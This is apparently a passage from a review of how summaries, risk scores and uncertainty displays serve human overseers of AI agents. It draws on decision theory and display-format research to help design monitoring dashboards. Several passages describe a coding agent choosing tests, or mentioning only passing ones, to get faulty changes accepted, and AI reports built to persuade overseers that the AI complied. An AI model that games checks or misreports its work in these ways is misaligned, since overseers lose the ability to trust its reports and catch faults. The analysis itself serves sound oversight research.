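The reverse is harder to prove. If one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 only for facts with two possible values. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed a later restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. Two summaries of the same log therefore often have no overall ranking, because if neither can be produced from the other, each is better for some decision.

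In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) used the theorem to prove that an explanation derived from an AI model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that the reader is not ideal. Some readers perceive the evidence imprecisely, and others understand it but choose badly. The people who benefited from the "bottom line" in Gleaves and Broniatowski's experiment may have had a different limit, since without that line they did not know what high values might indicate.

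### A hundred sessions in a hundred minutes

Time is the easiest limit to quantify. In a hypothetical example, an analyst has 100 minutes to check 100 sessions, 5 of which are faulty. Reading a session's log takes 20 minutes and reveals 90% of faults, while reading its summary takes 1 minute and reveals 50%.

| | Logs only | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions read | 5 | 100 |
| Faulty sessions among them, on average | 0.25 | 5 |
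| Share of those faults revealed | 90% | 50% |
| Faults found, on average | 0.225 | 2.5 |

The analyst finds about eleven times as many faults by reading summaries. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which compares a log with the summary of the same session. In that comparison the log is better, because the analyst finds 90% of faults from logs and 50% from summaries. But the analyst is choosing between five logs and a hundred summaries, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice because nobody could write the hundred summaries from the five logs.

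More generally, let p be the share of sessions that are faulty, t the minutes it takes to read about one session, and r the share of faults this reveals. In T minutes the analyst finds p × r × T/t faults on average, as long as there are sessions left to read. Since p and T are the same for logs and summaries, summaries find more if

r(summary) / t(summary) > r(log) / t(log)

A log takes 20 minutes to read and reveals 90% of faults, or 4.5% per minute. A one-minute summary is therefore better if it reveals more than 4.5% of faults, and a two-minute summary if it reveals more than 9%. These thresholds are the same whether faults are rare or common.

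The inequality stops applying after 100 minutes, when the analyst has read every summary and found 2.5 faults. An analyst reading logs would need about 18.5 hours to find as many, but would find 4.5 after reading all 100 logs, which takes just over 33 hours. A developer with only one session to check and 20 minutes to spare should read the log.

The example also leaves out false alarms. If the summaries made 10 of the 95 sound sessions look faulty, the analyst would have 12 or 13 suspicious sessions on average. Reading their logs would take another 250 minutes.

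### A fault that never appears in a summary

So far, every fault had the same chance of appearing in its summary. Suppose instead that four of the five faults are misused passwords, which appear in their summaries 62.5% of the time, and the fifth is a deletion of customer data, which never appears. The analyst still finds 2.5 of the five faults on average, or 50%, but would never find a deletion, even after reading ten thousand more summaries.

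In the same 100 minutes, an analyst who reads five logs finds an average of 0.18 misused passwords and 0.045 deletions. Reading only logs is therefore better if missing a deletion does more than about 52 times as much harm as missing a misused password, which is plausible for customer data.

The analyst could also combine the two, reading one randomly chosen log a day and 80 summaries. This catches about one fewer misused password every two days than reading only summaries, and finds a deletion about once every 111 days. Finding a deletion can justify what looks like a bad trade on any single day, because the team can then add deletions to the summaries, and every later summary can reveal them. The log has to be random because an analyst who opens only suspicious sessions will mostly see the kinds of fault that the summaries already cover.

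A summary's overall detection rate can therefore hide its failure to reveal any faults of a particular kind. Researchers have begun to measure what agents' own reports omit, and these measurements are most useful if they give a separate rate for each kind of fault.

### Enough for one decision but not for another

Statisticians call a summary sufficient if someone who has it would learn nothing more about the unknown fact from the full data. Few summaries of a log could meet this standard, but an overseer often doesn't need one that does. A way of summarizing logs is sufficient for a particular decision if logs that require different actions always get different summaries.

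Suppose a monitor can sort sessions into three groups, in which 2%, 30% and 90% of sessions are harmful. An analyst opens a session if the risk of harm is above 10%, but stops the agent only if the risk is above 50%.

| Risk of harm | Open the session? | Stop the agent? | Label on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | No | Low |
| 30% | Yes | No | High |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | High |

The analyst can decide which sessions to open from the labels alone, because the exact figures would not change those decisions. But the labels are too coarse for deciding which agents to stop. If the two upper groups are equally common, sessions labelled "high" have an average risk of 60%, so the analyst would stop all of these agents, including those with a risk of only 30%.

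A summary written for one decision causes problems when it reaches someone who has to make a different one. In the coding agent example, the analyst learned enough from the alert about credential use to revoke the password, but the executive couldn't determine from it whether to inform customers.

Sufficiency gives a more exact meaning to Broniatowski's rule that a display should contain only the detail a decision requires. Designers who know what overseers are trying to find out, but not how much risk overseers will accept, can use a test from Guo and colleagues' *Explanations are a Means to an End*. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a session is harmful, designers compare two displays at every possible threshold, meaning the level of risk at which an overseer switches from one action to the other. A display that is at least as good at every threshold is at least as good for any decision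 about that fact. Here, the two labels are as good as the three groups for thresholds below 30% or above 90%, and worse for those in between.

### Leaving things out to direct attention

Withholding details can help an overseer, even one who is free to skip them, by leading them to pay attention to other details. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, studied a mathematical model in which a sender wants a reader to decide well, but only the reader takes the effort of reading into account. They proved that providing all the information is always best if and only if the decision involves a single issue. If there are several, the sender can do better by withholding some information on one issue so that the reader pays attention to another. For example, an analyst given a long breakdown of an agent's computing costs might study it and then skim the part about passwords.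 The model does not show how often withholding information would help real analysts.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, modelled an algorithm that picks out a few features of each case. They tested it in a simulation with data on around 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home reduced the loss from wrong estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features, because the algorithm could leave out a true fact that would have misled the reader more than it helped. But the simulated readers' beliefs followed a formula. Selecting log lines this way would require knowing which true lines mislead real overseers, and nobody knows that yet for new kinds of fault.

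The effect of an omission also depends on what readers infer from it. Guo and Spiess distinguish sophisticated readers, who take into account why the algorithm chose certain facts, from naive readers, who consider only the facts themselves. If summaries always list any deletions, a sophisticated reader who sees none listed can infer that the agent deleted nothing, while a naive reader assumes whatever is usual. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and they recommend designing for naive readers. An overseer's screen would then state "no deletions" explicitly.

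### When the writer wants a particular decision

Lipnowski and colleagues, like Guo and Spiess, assume that whoever selects the information wants the reader to decide well. But a vendor may want an overseer to approve a system's work whether or not it is sound, and training may have made an agent behave as if it wanted this too. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how much a sender with this aim can gain when the reader is perfectly rational and knows the sender's aim.

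"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of the investigation honestly, but the prosecutor decides what to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

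Out of 100 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which in the model is enough for the judge to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |
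| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty. No one has lied, but the judge reaches no more correct verdicts than with no evidence.

A coding agent that chooses its own tests is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose 81 of 100 code changes are sound, and a developer accepts a change only if it is at least 90% likely to be sound. Without further information, the developer accepts none. The agent could choose tests that all 81 sound changes pass, along with 9 of the 19 faulty ones. Then 90 changes pass, and each is 90% likely to be sound, so the developer accepts them all. If the developer insisted on 99%, the agent would have to choose stricter tests, which fewer than one faulty change would pass on average.

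Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that whenever the reader takes the action the sender likes least, the reader can be certain it is the right one. In the example, every change that fails the tests is faulty. An overseer therefore has more reason to believe an agent when it admits a problem than when it says there is none.

The model assumes that the sender cannot hide or distort a result once it is known, but an agent can run ten tests and mention only the eight that passed. The developer may also not know how the agent chose the tests. In both respects, real overseers are worse off than the judge. A link to the log helps because the agent does not write the log.

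*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to what AI systems write about whether they followed instructions. Developers train many AI systems on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer answers that make them believe the system complied. On this account, training produces persuasive reports even if the system has no intention to deceive. That is plausible, but in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model the receiver knows how the sender produces its signals, and most users of AI don't know how a system produces its reports.

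In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied how much a rational reader can still learn from such a sender. In their model, a person guesses a series of yes-or-no facts, and an AI tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. Even if the AI chooses the strategy that helps the person most from among those that are best for itself, the person's score is at most one and a half times what it would be without the AI. If the facts are independent of each other, the person gains nothing, as in the judge's case. These are upper limits, so they do not guarantee that an overseer would learn anything from a misaligned agent's summary.

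### Measuring what information is worth

Blackwell's framework also provides a way to measure the value of a display. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a piece of information V as

R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal reader who has V, and R(∅) is the average payoff of one who knows only the base rates. In their example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella has a payoff of −100, and carrying one on a dry day has a payoff of −50. If it rains on 30% of days, the best policy without a forecast is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average payoff of −30 a day. A perfect forecast raises that average to 0, so it is worth 30 a day. A forecast that never changes the decision is worth nothing, even if it is accurate.

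A designer mostly needs to know what V would add to what people already use. To measure this, Guo and colleagues treat people's decisions, D, as a source of information too:

R(D and V) − R(D)

If this difference is small, either V is irrelevant or people have already taken it into account. If it is large, they are missing something useful.

They applied these measures to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, so they made poor use of those predictions. Flickering faces would have added more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions, which suggests that a display should point them out.

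Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts which AI helps people more. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AI models. One model had more to add because it used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from the participants. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, barely more than the other model's 6.0. Highlighting the features through which the better model added information increased the reduction to 6.9 points. A standard explanation, which showed how each feature had affected the predicted price, reduced error by 5.9 points, no better than giving no explanation. The researchers had built the better model's advantage into the task, so the result is a proof of concept.

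*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes what a signal would be worth if people used it optimally from what they actually gain from it, which may be less because they misread it or give it the wrong weight. The gap can be wide. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out findings in a text that an existing recommendation had missed. They then asked 232 people to judge whether chatbot conversations were toxic. Everyone could read the whole conversation and saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one group of annotators.

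| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings the recommendation had missed | 60.9% |
| Direct prediction from a model trained on the task | 48.2% |

The direct prediction contained the most information for an ideal reader, but it did not help people. The findings did help, even though they came from a conversation people already had in front of them. This is good evidence that limited readers can benefit from a selection of what they have already seen. It does not show that they would have done as well without the full conversation, because everyone had it.

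Extra detail can also stop helping an ideal reader before it stops helping a real one. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which the overseer had to work out whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The overseer saw between one and five features of the model's internal activity. Three features gave an ideal reader nearly all the value, but the simulated overseer, a language model, kept improving up to five, so a designer who relied only on the ideal reader would have stopped at three.

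All these measures require past cases with known outcomes. If no one has recorded an agent deleting customer data, the number of deleted rows will seem to have no value, and a designer may remove it from the screen. *ComplLLM* has a related weakness because it filters out infrequent findings, which can include ones that matter to experts. A cardiologist who reviewed some of its output noticed that it had missed one patient's history of heart problems.

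## How should a risk score be shown, and to whom?

An analyst who sees a monitor's score of 0.81 can't tell from the number alone whether it is a probability or only means that the session looks more suspicious than one with a score of 0.60. People also judge the same probability differently depending on whether they see it as a percentage, a count, a word or a colour. Psychologists have compared these formats in hundreds of experiments, mostly with patients, students and members of the public. Fewer experiments have compared ways of showing an AI system's own uncertainty, and their results are less encouraging.

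### One alert in six formats

In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month, and 10 of them involve misbehaviour. Its monitor flags 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990 sessions, or about 200. The analyst therefore receives about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real, so a flagged session has roughly a 4% chance of involving misbehaviour.

If 0.1% of sessions involve misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of sound sessions, a flagged session has a 4.3% chance of involving misbehaviour. Many people would expect a much higher figure. It is low because of the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that involve misbehaviour. Sound sessions outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of them produces most of the alerts. An alert is still informative, because it raises the risk 43-fold, from 0.1% to 4.3%.

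| Format | What the analyst sees | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.1% of sessions involve misbehaviour; the monitor flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest | The base rate and both of the monitor's rates | The 4%, which the analyst has to calculate |
| Natural frequency | 9 of the 209 flagged sessions involve misbehaviour | The risk and the number of cases behind it | The tenth session, which the monitor missed |
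| Icon array | 209 dots, 9 of them dark | The proportion, at a glance | The missed session, and exact figures unless someone counts |
| Word | "Misbehaviour likely" | A warning | All the figures |
| Colour band | Red | A suggested action | How close the session is to the next band |
| Range | 2% to 8% | How uncertain the estimate is | The best estimate and the cases behind it |

The range is a 95% confidence interval. It is wide because there were only nine real cases. It applies only if future sessions resemble these 209, so it does not cover new kinds of misbehaviour.

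The word "likely" is vague, and it is also wrong when the chance of misbehaviour is 4%. A designer might choose it because the session is much more likely than others to involve misbehaviour.

### Natural frequencies

A natural frequency is a risk stated as counts from one population. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that such counts make the calculation easier. An analyst who has only the conditional probabilities needs Bayes' theorem:

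p(misbehaviour | flag) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

With the counts, the same calculation is

9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 0.043

The second version has fewer steps and uses whole numbers. The analyst can also ignore the base rate, because the counts already reflect it.

To test this, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg two versions of each of 15 problems, a week apart. Some versions gave the base rate and both of the test's rates, while others gave only the two figures the calculation needed. An answer counted as correct only if it was right, allowing for rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method.

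| Share of problems solved | Three pieces of information | Only the two needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

Removing a figure helped students who had probabilities, but changing the format helped more. With frequencies, the number of figures made little difference.

One of the students' most common mistakes was to multiply the base rate by the share of real cases that the test catches. This would give 0.09% for the invented alert, and an analyst who made this mistake would dismiss the alert. Others were to take that share itself as the answer (90%) or to subtract the false-alarm rate from it (88%). An analyst who made either of these mistakes would treat the alert as almost certain proof.

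Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also describe a shortcut for rare events, dividing the base rate by the false-alarm rate. Here that gives 0.1% / 2% = 5%, close to the true figure. The shortcut works if the test catches most real cases and false alarms greatly outnumber them, as they often do in monitoring.

Later research confirmed the benefit but showed its limits. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 effects from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies helped on average. Their advantage over probabilities was smaller when both versions came with a visual aid or included only the necessary figures. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three quarters were wrong even with natural frequencies. The benefit may also go mainly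 to people who are already good with numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found this pattern among 342 college students.

Another way to simplify the calculation is to use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag misbehaviour than sound work. Here it is 90% / 2%, or 45. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 999 by 45 gives odds of 45 to 999, which is again a probability of 4.3%. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a preregistered trial with medical and psychology students, in which 36% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 22% with likelihood ratios. Among the psychology students alone, the difference was not significant.

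All these experiments tested whether people can work out a risk. A dashboard can do the calculation and show "4%", and the experiments do not establish that analysts would judge worse from that than from "9 of 209". In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed several experiments on single risks in which people calculated more accurately with percentages than with counts, and several in which the format made no difference. One clear advantage of counts is that they show how many cases the 4% is based on, and a screen has room for both formats.

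Either figure becomes outdated when the base rate changes. If misbehaviour became ten times as common and the monitor worked as before, it would flag 90 real cases and 198 false ones. The risk for a flagged session would then be 31%, but a dashboard using last month's counts would still show 4%.

### Neglect of the denominator

People often notice the number of cases but give too little attention to the total, which psychologists call denominator neglect. *Leveraging Math Cognition to Combat Health Innumeracy* attributes such biases to a habit of treating fractions and percentages like whole numbers.

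Suppose another team's monitor flags 600 sessions, of which 12 are real. An analyst who compares only the counts, 12 with 9, will take the other team's alerts more seriously, although only 2% of them are real. Ellen Peters, a psychologist who studies numeracy, and her colleagues showed people making the same mistake in 2006 with bowls of jellybeans. Participants could win a prize by drawing a coloured bean from one of two bowls, one with 9 coloured beans in 100 and the other with 1 in 10. About a third of the less numerate participants chose the bowl with nine coloured beans, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

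Using the same denominator for every risk makes this mistake less likely. The two teams' figures would then be 43 and 20 per 1,000 alerts. The review by Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match.

A dashboard should avoid the "1 in X" form, particularly in lists that analysts use to decide which session to open first. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that "1 in 100" tends to make a risk seem higher than "1%" does, and that people find it hard to compare two risks in this form. A companion review of 466 findings, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), rates the evidence for this effect on perceived risk as moderate to strong. Denominator neglect suggests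 instead that "1 in 23" should seem less alarming than "9 in 209", because one is less than nine. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* cites an older review that found such a pattern, but the newer evidence points the other way.

Icon arrays make the denominator visible. Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023), in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, note that earlier research found they improve people's understanding of a treatment's benefits and risks compared with numbers. But Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence that adding an array showing both the cases and the total to the numbers helps people identify the higher of two risks. Adding icons for the cases alone did not seem to help, and their companion review found that such icons change how large a risk seems. A row of nine red warning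 symbols on a dashboard also shows only the cases, because it omits the 200 false alarms.

*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* concludes that research does not yet support animating the array or making it interactive. In one of the better experiments that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people were better at finding the lowest-risk treatment with a static array than when they had to draw the risk themselves.

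### Probability words

Words such as "likely" are popular because they don't suggest more precision than the writer has. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives them fixed meanings in its reports: "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences from a report, some with the probability word changed. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought was intended. Only 8% of those who weren't shown the definitions gave a range for "likely" entirely above 66%, compared with 16% of those who had seen the definitions and could reopen them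 with a click. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, ran the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

In both studies, printing the numerical range next to the word improved understanding. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *Verbal probabilities* with 924 people, about half of them from Australia, who read statements from US intelligence reports. On average, the range a person gave for a word overlapped 32% with the official range when the word appeared alone, and 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Providing the ranges through a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, brought no substantial improvement.

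Few people look up a definition that isn't in front of them. Wintle and colleagues report that in an earlier online survey by Budescu and colleagues, participants opened the linked table only one time in eight. A drill-down link can provide evidence to an analyst who has a question, but it is a poor place to define a word that the analyst believes they already understand.

When a risk is shown as a word with a numerical range, the range may provide all the benefit. Experiments published in 2021 found that a word with a range conveyed the intended probability no better than numbers alone. A word can also make a risk seem larger. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written health information and found that people thought side effects were more probable when they read words instead of numbers.

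In a large experiment covered by Ancker and colleagues' review, people remembered a cancer risk best when it was a whole number, and less well with each added decimal place, up to three. "4%" is therefore better than "4.306%", which is also more precise than nine real cases can support.

### Colour bands and cut-offs

Colour bands divide a continuous risk at thresholds. Suppose the dashboard shows sessions in red if their risk is 4% or more, and in amber if it is between 1% and 4%. A session at 3.9% has almost the same risk as one at 4.1%, but it appears in the same colour as one at 1.1%. If analysts open every red session and no amber ones, they will find the 41 cases of misbehaviour among 1,000 sessions at 4.1% but miss the 39 among 1,000 sessions at 3.9%.

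The alert also depends on a threshold, and the tenth case in the example may have been just below it. Suppose the company lowers the threshold enough to catch this case, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 5%. The monitor would then flag about 510 sessions, of which only 10, or 2%, would be real cases. Analysts would have to open about 300 more sessions to find one more case. That might be worthwhile for deletions of customer data but not for minor breaches of policy, and a red label doesn't show that this choice was made.

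Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that labels help people recognise which category a risk belongs to. In one experiment, women classified a risk more accurately with a number line divided into labelled zones than with displays that gave the category only in text. A marker on such a line would also show when a session was just below the cut-off.

Printing the number next to the colour may not be enough. Ancker and colleagues cite a well-conducted experiment in which the word "abnormal" on a test result influenced people so strongly that adding the actual risk made no further difference. If "red" has the same effect, an analyst may treat a 4% risk and a 90% risk alike even with both figures on the screen. The remedy would be more bands, or bands named after what the analyst should do ("open today", "stop the agent now") rather than how bad things look.

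Showing the average risk alongside the score is also useful. Two experiments in the same review suggest that people are better at telling whether their own risk is high if they also see the typical risk. The invented alert would then show "4%, compared with 0.1% for all sessions".

### Formats for different decisions

These reviews belong to the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which looked for the best ways to present health figures and concluded that no format is best for everything. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker explain that a relative difference, such as "43 times the usual risk", influences people's beliefs and intentions more strongly, while people calculate more accurately with the absolute risks. An organisation might therefore prefer the relative figure if it wants analysts to take alerts seriously, but it should show the absolute risks if it wants them to divide their time sensibly.

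The person who sets the monitor's threshold needs all the counts: 9 cases caught, 1 missed, 200 false alarms and 9,790 sound sessions not flagged. The figure "9 of 209" omits the missed case, so it can't show what a stricter or looser threshold would achieve.

The analyst deciding whether to open a session needs the risk for similar sessions, and perhaps the average for comparison. The missed case is irrelevant to that decision.

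The executive hears about the session only after the analyst has opened it. By then the analyst usually knows whether the agent misbehaved, and the 4% no longer matters. If the report still quotes the monitor's score, the executive may think the matter is in doubt, or may read "0.81" as the strength of the evidence.

### Skill with numbers, and confidence in it

People in the same job also differ in how well they understand numbers. Researchers measure objective numeracy with a test. In their experiment with the "bottom line", Gleaves and Broniatowski used a common test by Isaac Lipkus and colleagues, which asks questions such as whether 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 is the biggest risk. Researchers measure subjective numeracy with a questionnaire, in which people rate their own ability, for example with fractions, and say whether they prefer numbers to words. The questionnaire is quicker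 and less unpleasant than a test, but it measures people's confidence and preferences.

In Gleaves and Broniatowski's study, participants' self-rated ability had almost no correlation with their test scores. People with higher test scores copied the tool's figures more accurately, but the study found no link between numeracy and how strongly people suspected a campaign. People who scored higher and people who rated themselves higher both felt more strongly that they understood the tool's results. An overseer may therefore feel that they understand a result only because they are confident in their ability.

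In 2019, Peters and colleagues studied mismatches between numeracy and confidence in people's finances and in patients with lupus, a chronic disease. Among patients with high numeracy, 7% of the confident ones had predicted disease activity that suggested a need for more treatment, compared with 31% of those who lacked confidence. Among patients with low numeracy and high confidence, the figure was 44%. The researchers propose that confidence makes people persist with numbers, which helps if they have the skill but leads to unnoticed mistakes if they don't. The study was correlational, so something else about these patients may have caused the difference. Still, the finding is a reason not to let analysts choose a more numerical dashboard simply because they feel comfortable with numbers.

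Removing figures can help too. In 2007, Peters, Judith Hibbard and colleagues published three experiments in which a total of 303 adults compared hospitals. People understood more, and more often chose the hospital with better care, when they saw only the most relevant information on quality. They also did better when a higher number meant better care, such as nurses per patient instead of patients per nurse. People with low numeracy especially benefited.

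These experiments are some of the best evidence that an overseer can decide better with fewer figures. But the researchers had decided beforehand what a good choice was and which facts mattered for it. Someone who cared mostly about cost could sensibly have chosen another hospital, and would have needed the figures that were left out. Designers of alerts have the same problem with new kinds of misbehaviour, because they may not know beforehand which facts an overseer will need.

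It is also unclear why the simpler displays worked. Gleaves and Broniatowski discuss an earlier paper by Hibbard and Peters, in which highlighting the meaning of information helped less numerate people understand it and make better decisions. Hibbard and Peters thought this was because it reduced mental effort, but Gleaves and Broniatowski object that conveying the gist differs from reducing effort. A designer can mostly help by removing things if the benefit comes from reducing effort, but adding an interpretation is more important if the benefit comes from conveying the gist, even if that makes the screen fuller.

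### An AI's statement of its own uncertainty

So far, the risk has come from counting past alerts. Many AI systems also attach a confidence score to each output, which is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, when a calibrated model gives cases a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them turn out to be positive. If the invented monitor gave each of its 209 flagged sessions a score of 0.81, the score would be very badly calibrated, because only 4% of those sessions are true positives.

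Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether correcting such scores helps people. Online participants judged each of 15 images of skin lesions, 3 of them cancers, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. One group saw no confidence score, a second saw the model's raw confidence, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, meaning how often the AI is right in such cases.

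The calibrated percentage brought no significant benefit over the raw one. The frequency format helped participants adjust how much they relied on the AI and made them less inclined to stick to their first judgement. Calibrating a score is therefore not enough if people don't know how to use it. But the experiment was narrow. The AI was wrong about only three of the images, too few to measure overreliance well, and the researchers checked the calibration on just 50 images. Participants also preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, so how readily they changed their answer depended on what they had first chosen. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a frequency format improved people's trust in the AI's stronger suggestions without making their decisions more accurate.

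Several other studies found changes in behaviour without better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted an AI's confident recommendations more often than its hesitant ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In other research it reviews, hedged language made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart (in signal detection terms, their criterion changed but their sensitivity did not).

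Showing people more detail about a model's uncertainty does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could search the web and open links to sources. The model's text was always the same, but the way its uncertainty was displayed varied.

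| Uncertainty shown for | Display | Effect compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | One bar | Less confidence in one's own answer |
| Each reasoning step | A diagram of linked claims | Less confidence, and less checking of outside sources |
| Each word | Red shading | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The diagram is the most worrying for oversight because it seems to have replaced checking. It showed which steps the model had low confidence in, and people who saw it looked at outside sources less often, even though a model can have high confidence in a false claim. Showing uncertainty inside a trace could therefore make overseers less likely to open the drill-downs that lead to actual evidence.

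The experiment doesn't show that the level of detail alone caused these effects. The bar and the diagram used percentages the model stated when asked, while the shading used the probabilities with which it produced each word. The three displays also looked completely different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, since each level of detail requires its own method. But a better diagram or better estimates might have produced different results.

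Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, so the explanations made no difference. People were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain. But they were nearly as confident after wrong advice (averages between 5.59 and 5.76) as after correct advice, so their confidence was a poor warning that the AI had made a mistake.

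### Tests on professionals

Most of these findings come from studies of people who were not doing their own jobs. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews covered only health-related numbers and excluded studies of professional audiences. So their results on icon arrays, matching denominators and labels are reasonable starting points for a dashboard but need testing on analysts.

Among formats tested on professionals, natural frequencies have the best support. Physicians misjudge probabilities much as students do. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the risk of breast cancer after a positive mammogram between 70% and 80%, when it was 7.8%. The two psychologists later asked 24 experienced physicians about a positive screening test for colon cancer, and the answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The correct answer was about 5%, close to the figure for the invented alert.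 When physicians were given frequencies, 46% of their answers were right, according to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), and the format helped in all four diagnostic tasks. An analyst who judges alerts faces a very similar calculation, so this result probably carries over, but more than half of the physicians' answers were still wrong with frequencies.

Professionals don't always agree on what words like "likely" mean either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports how professional avalanche forecasters and users of their forecasts interpreted "likely". When they had to answer with a frequency, 53% of the forecasters and 54% of the users chose 50% or less. Only 18% of users who answered on a percentage scale chose 50% or less, which suggests that much of the confusion came from how the question was asked. Wintle and colleagues add that weather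 forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for such words, still interpret them differently from one context to another. A company can't assume that a glossary and a training session will make its analysts mean the same thing by "likely".

Displays of an AI's uncertainty have been tested less in workplaces. One small evaluation is *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), which tested a prototype that experts helped design. Participants were less confident in their decisions when they saw the forecast's uncertainty, and adding its past accuracy did not significantly change this. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Lower confidence would be an improvement if it led people to check doubtful forecasts, but showing that would require measuring what they checked and which errors they caught.

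## Does a fuller explanation help people catch an AI's errors?

A risk score can make an analyst suspicious of a session, but it doesn't show them where to look. An explanation of how the system arrived at its output lets anyone who can follow it look for the step that went wrong, which is why many people want AI to be transparent. In experiments on AI advice, however, fuller explanations have often made people more confident or more willing to agree without making them better at finding errors. Operators of automated vehicles and power plants, by contrast, have often done better with displays that show more of what the automation is doing.

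### A pricing model with its workings on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the same predicted price. The experiments varied only whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants saw the whole calculation, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, or just the result.

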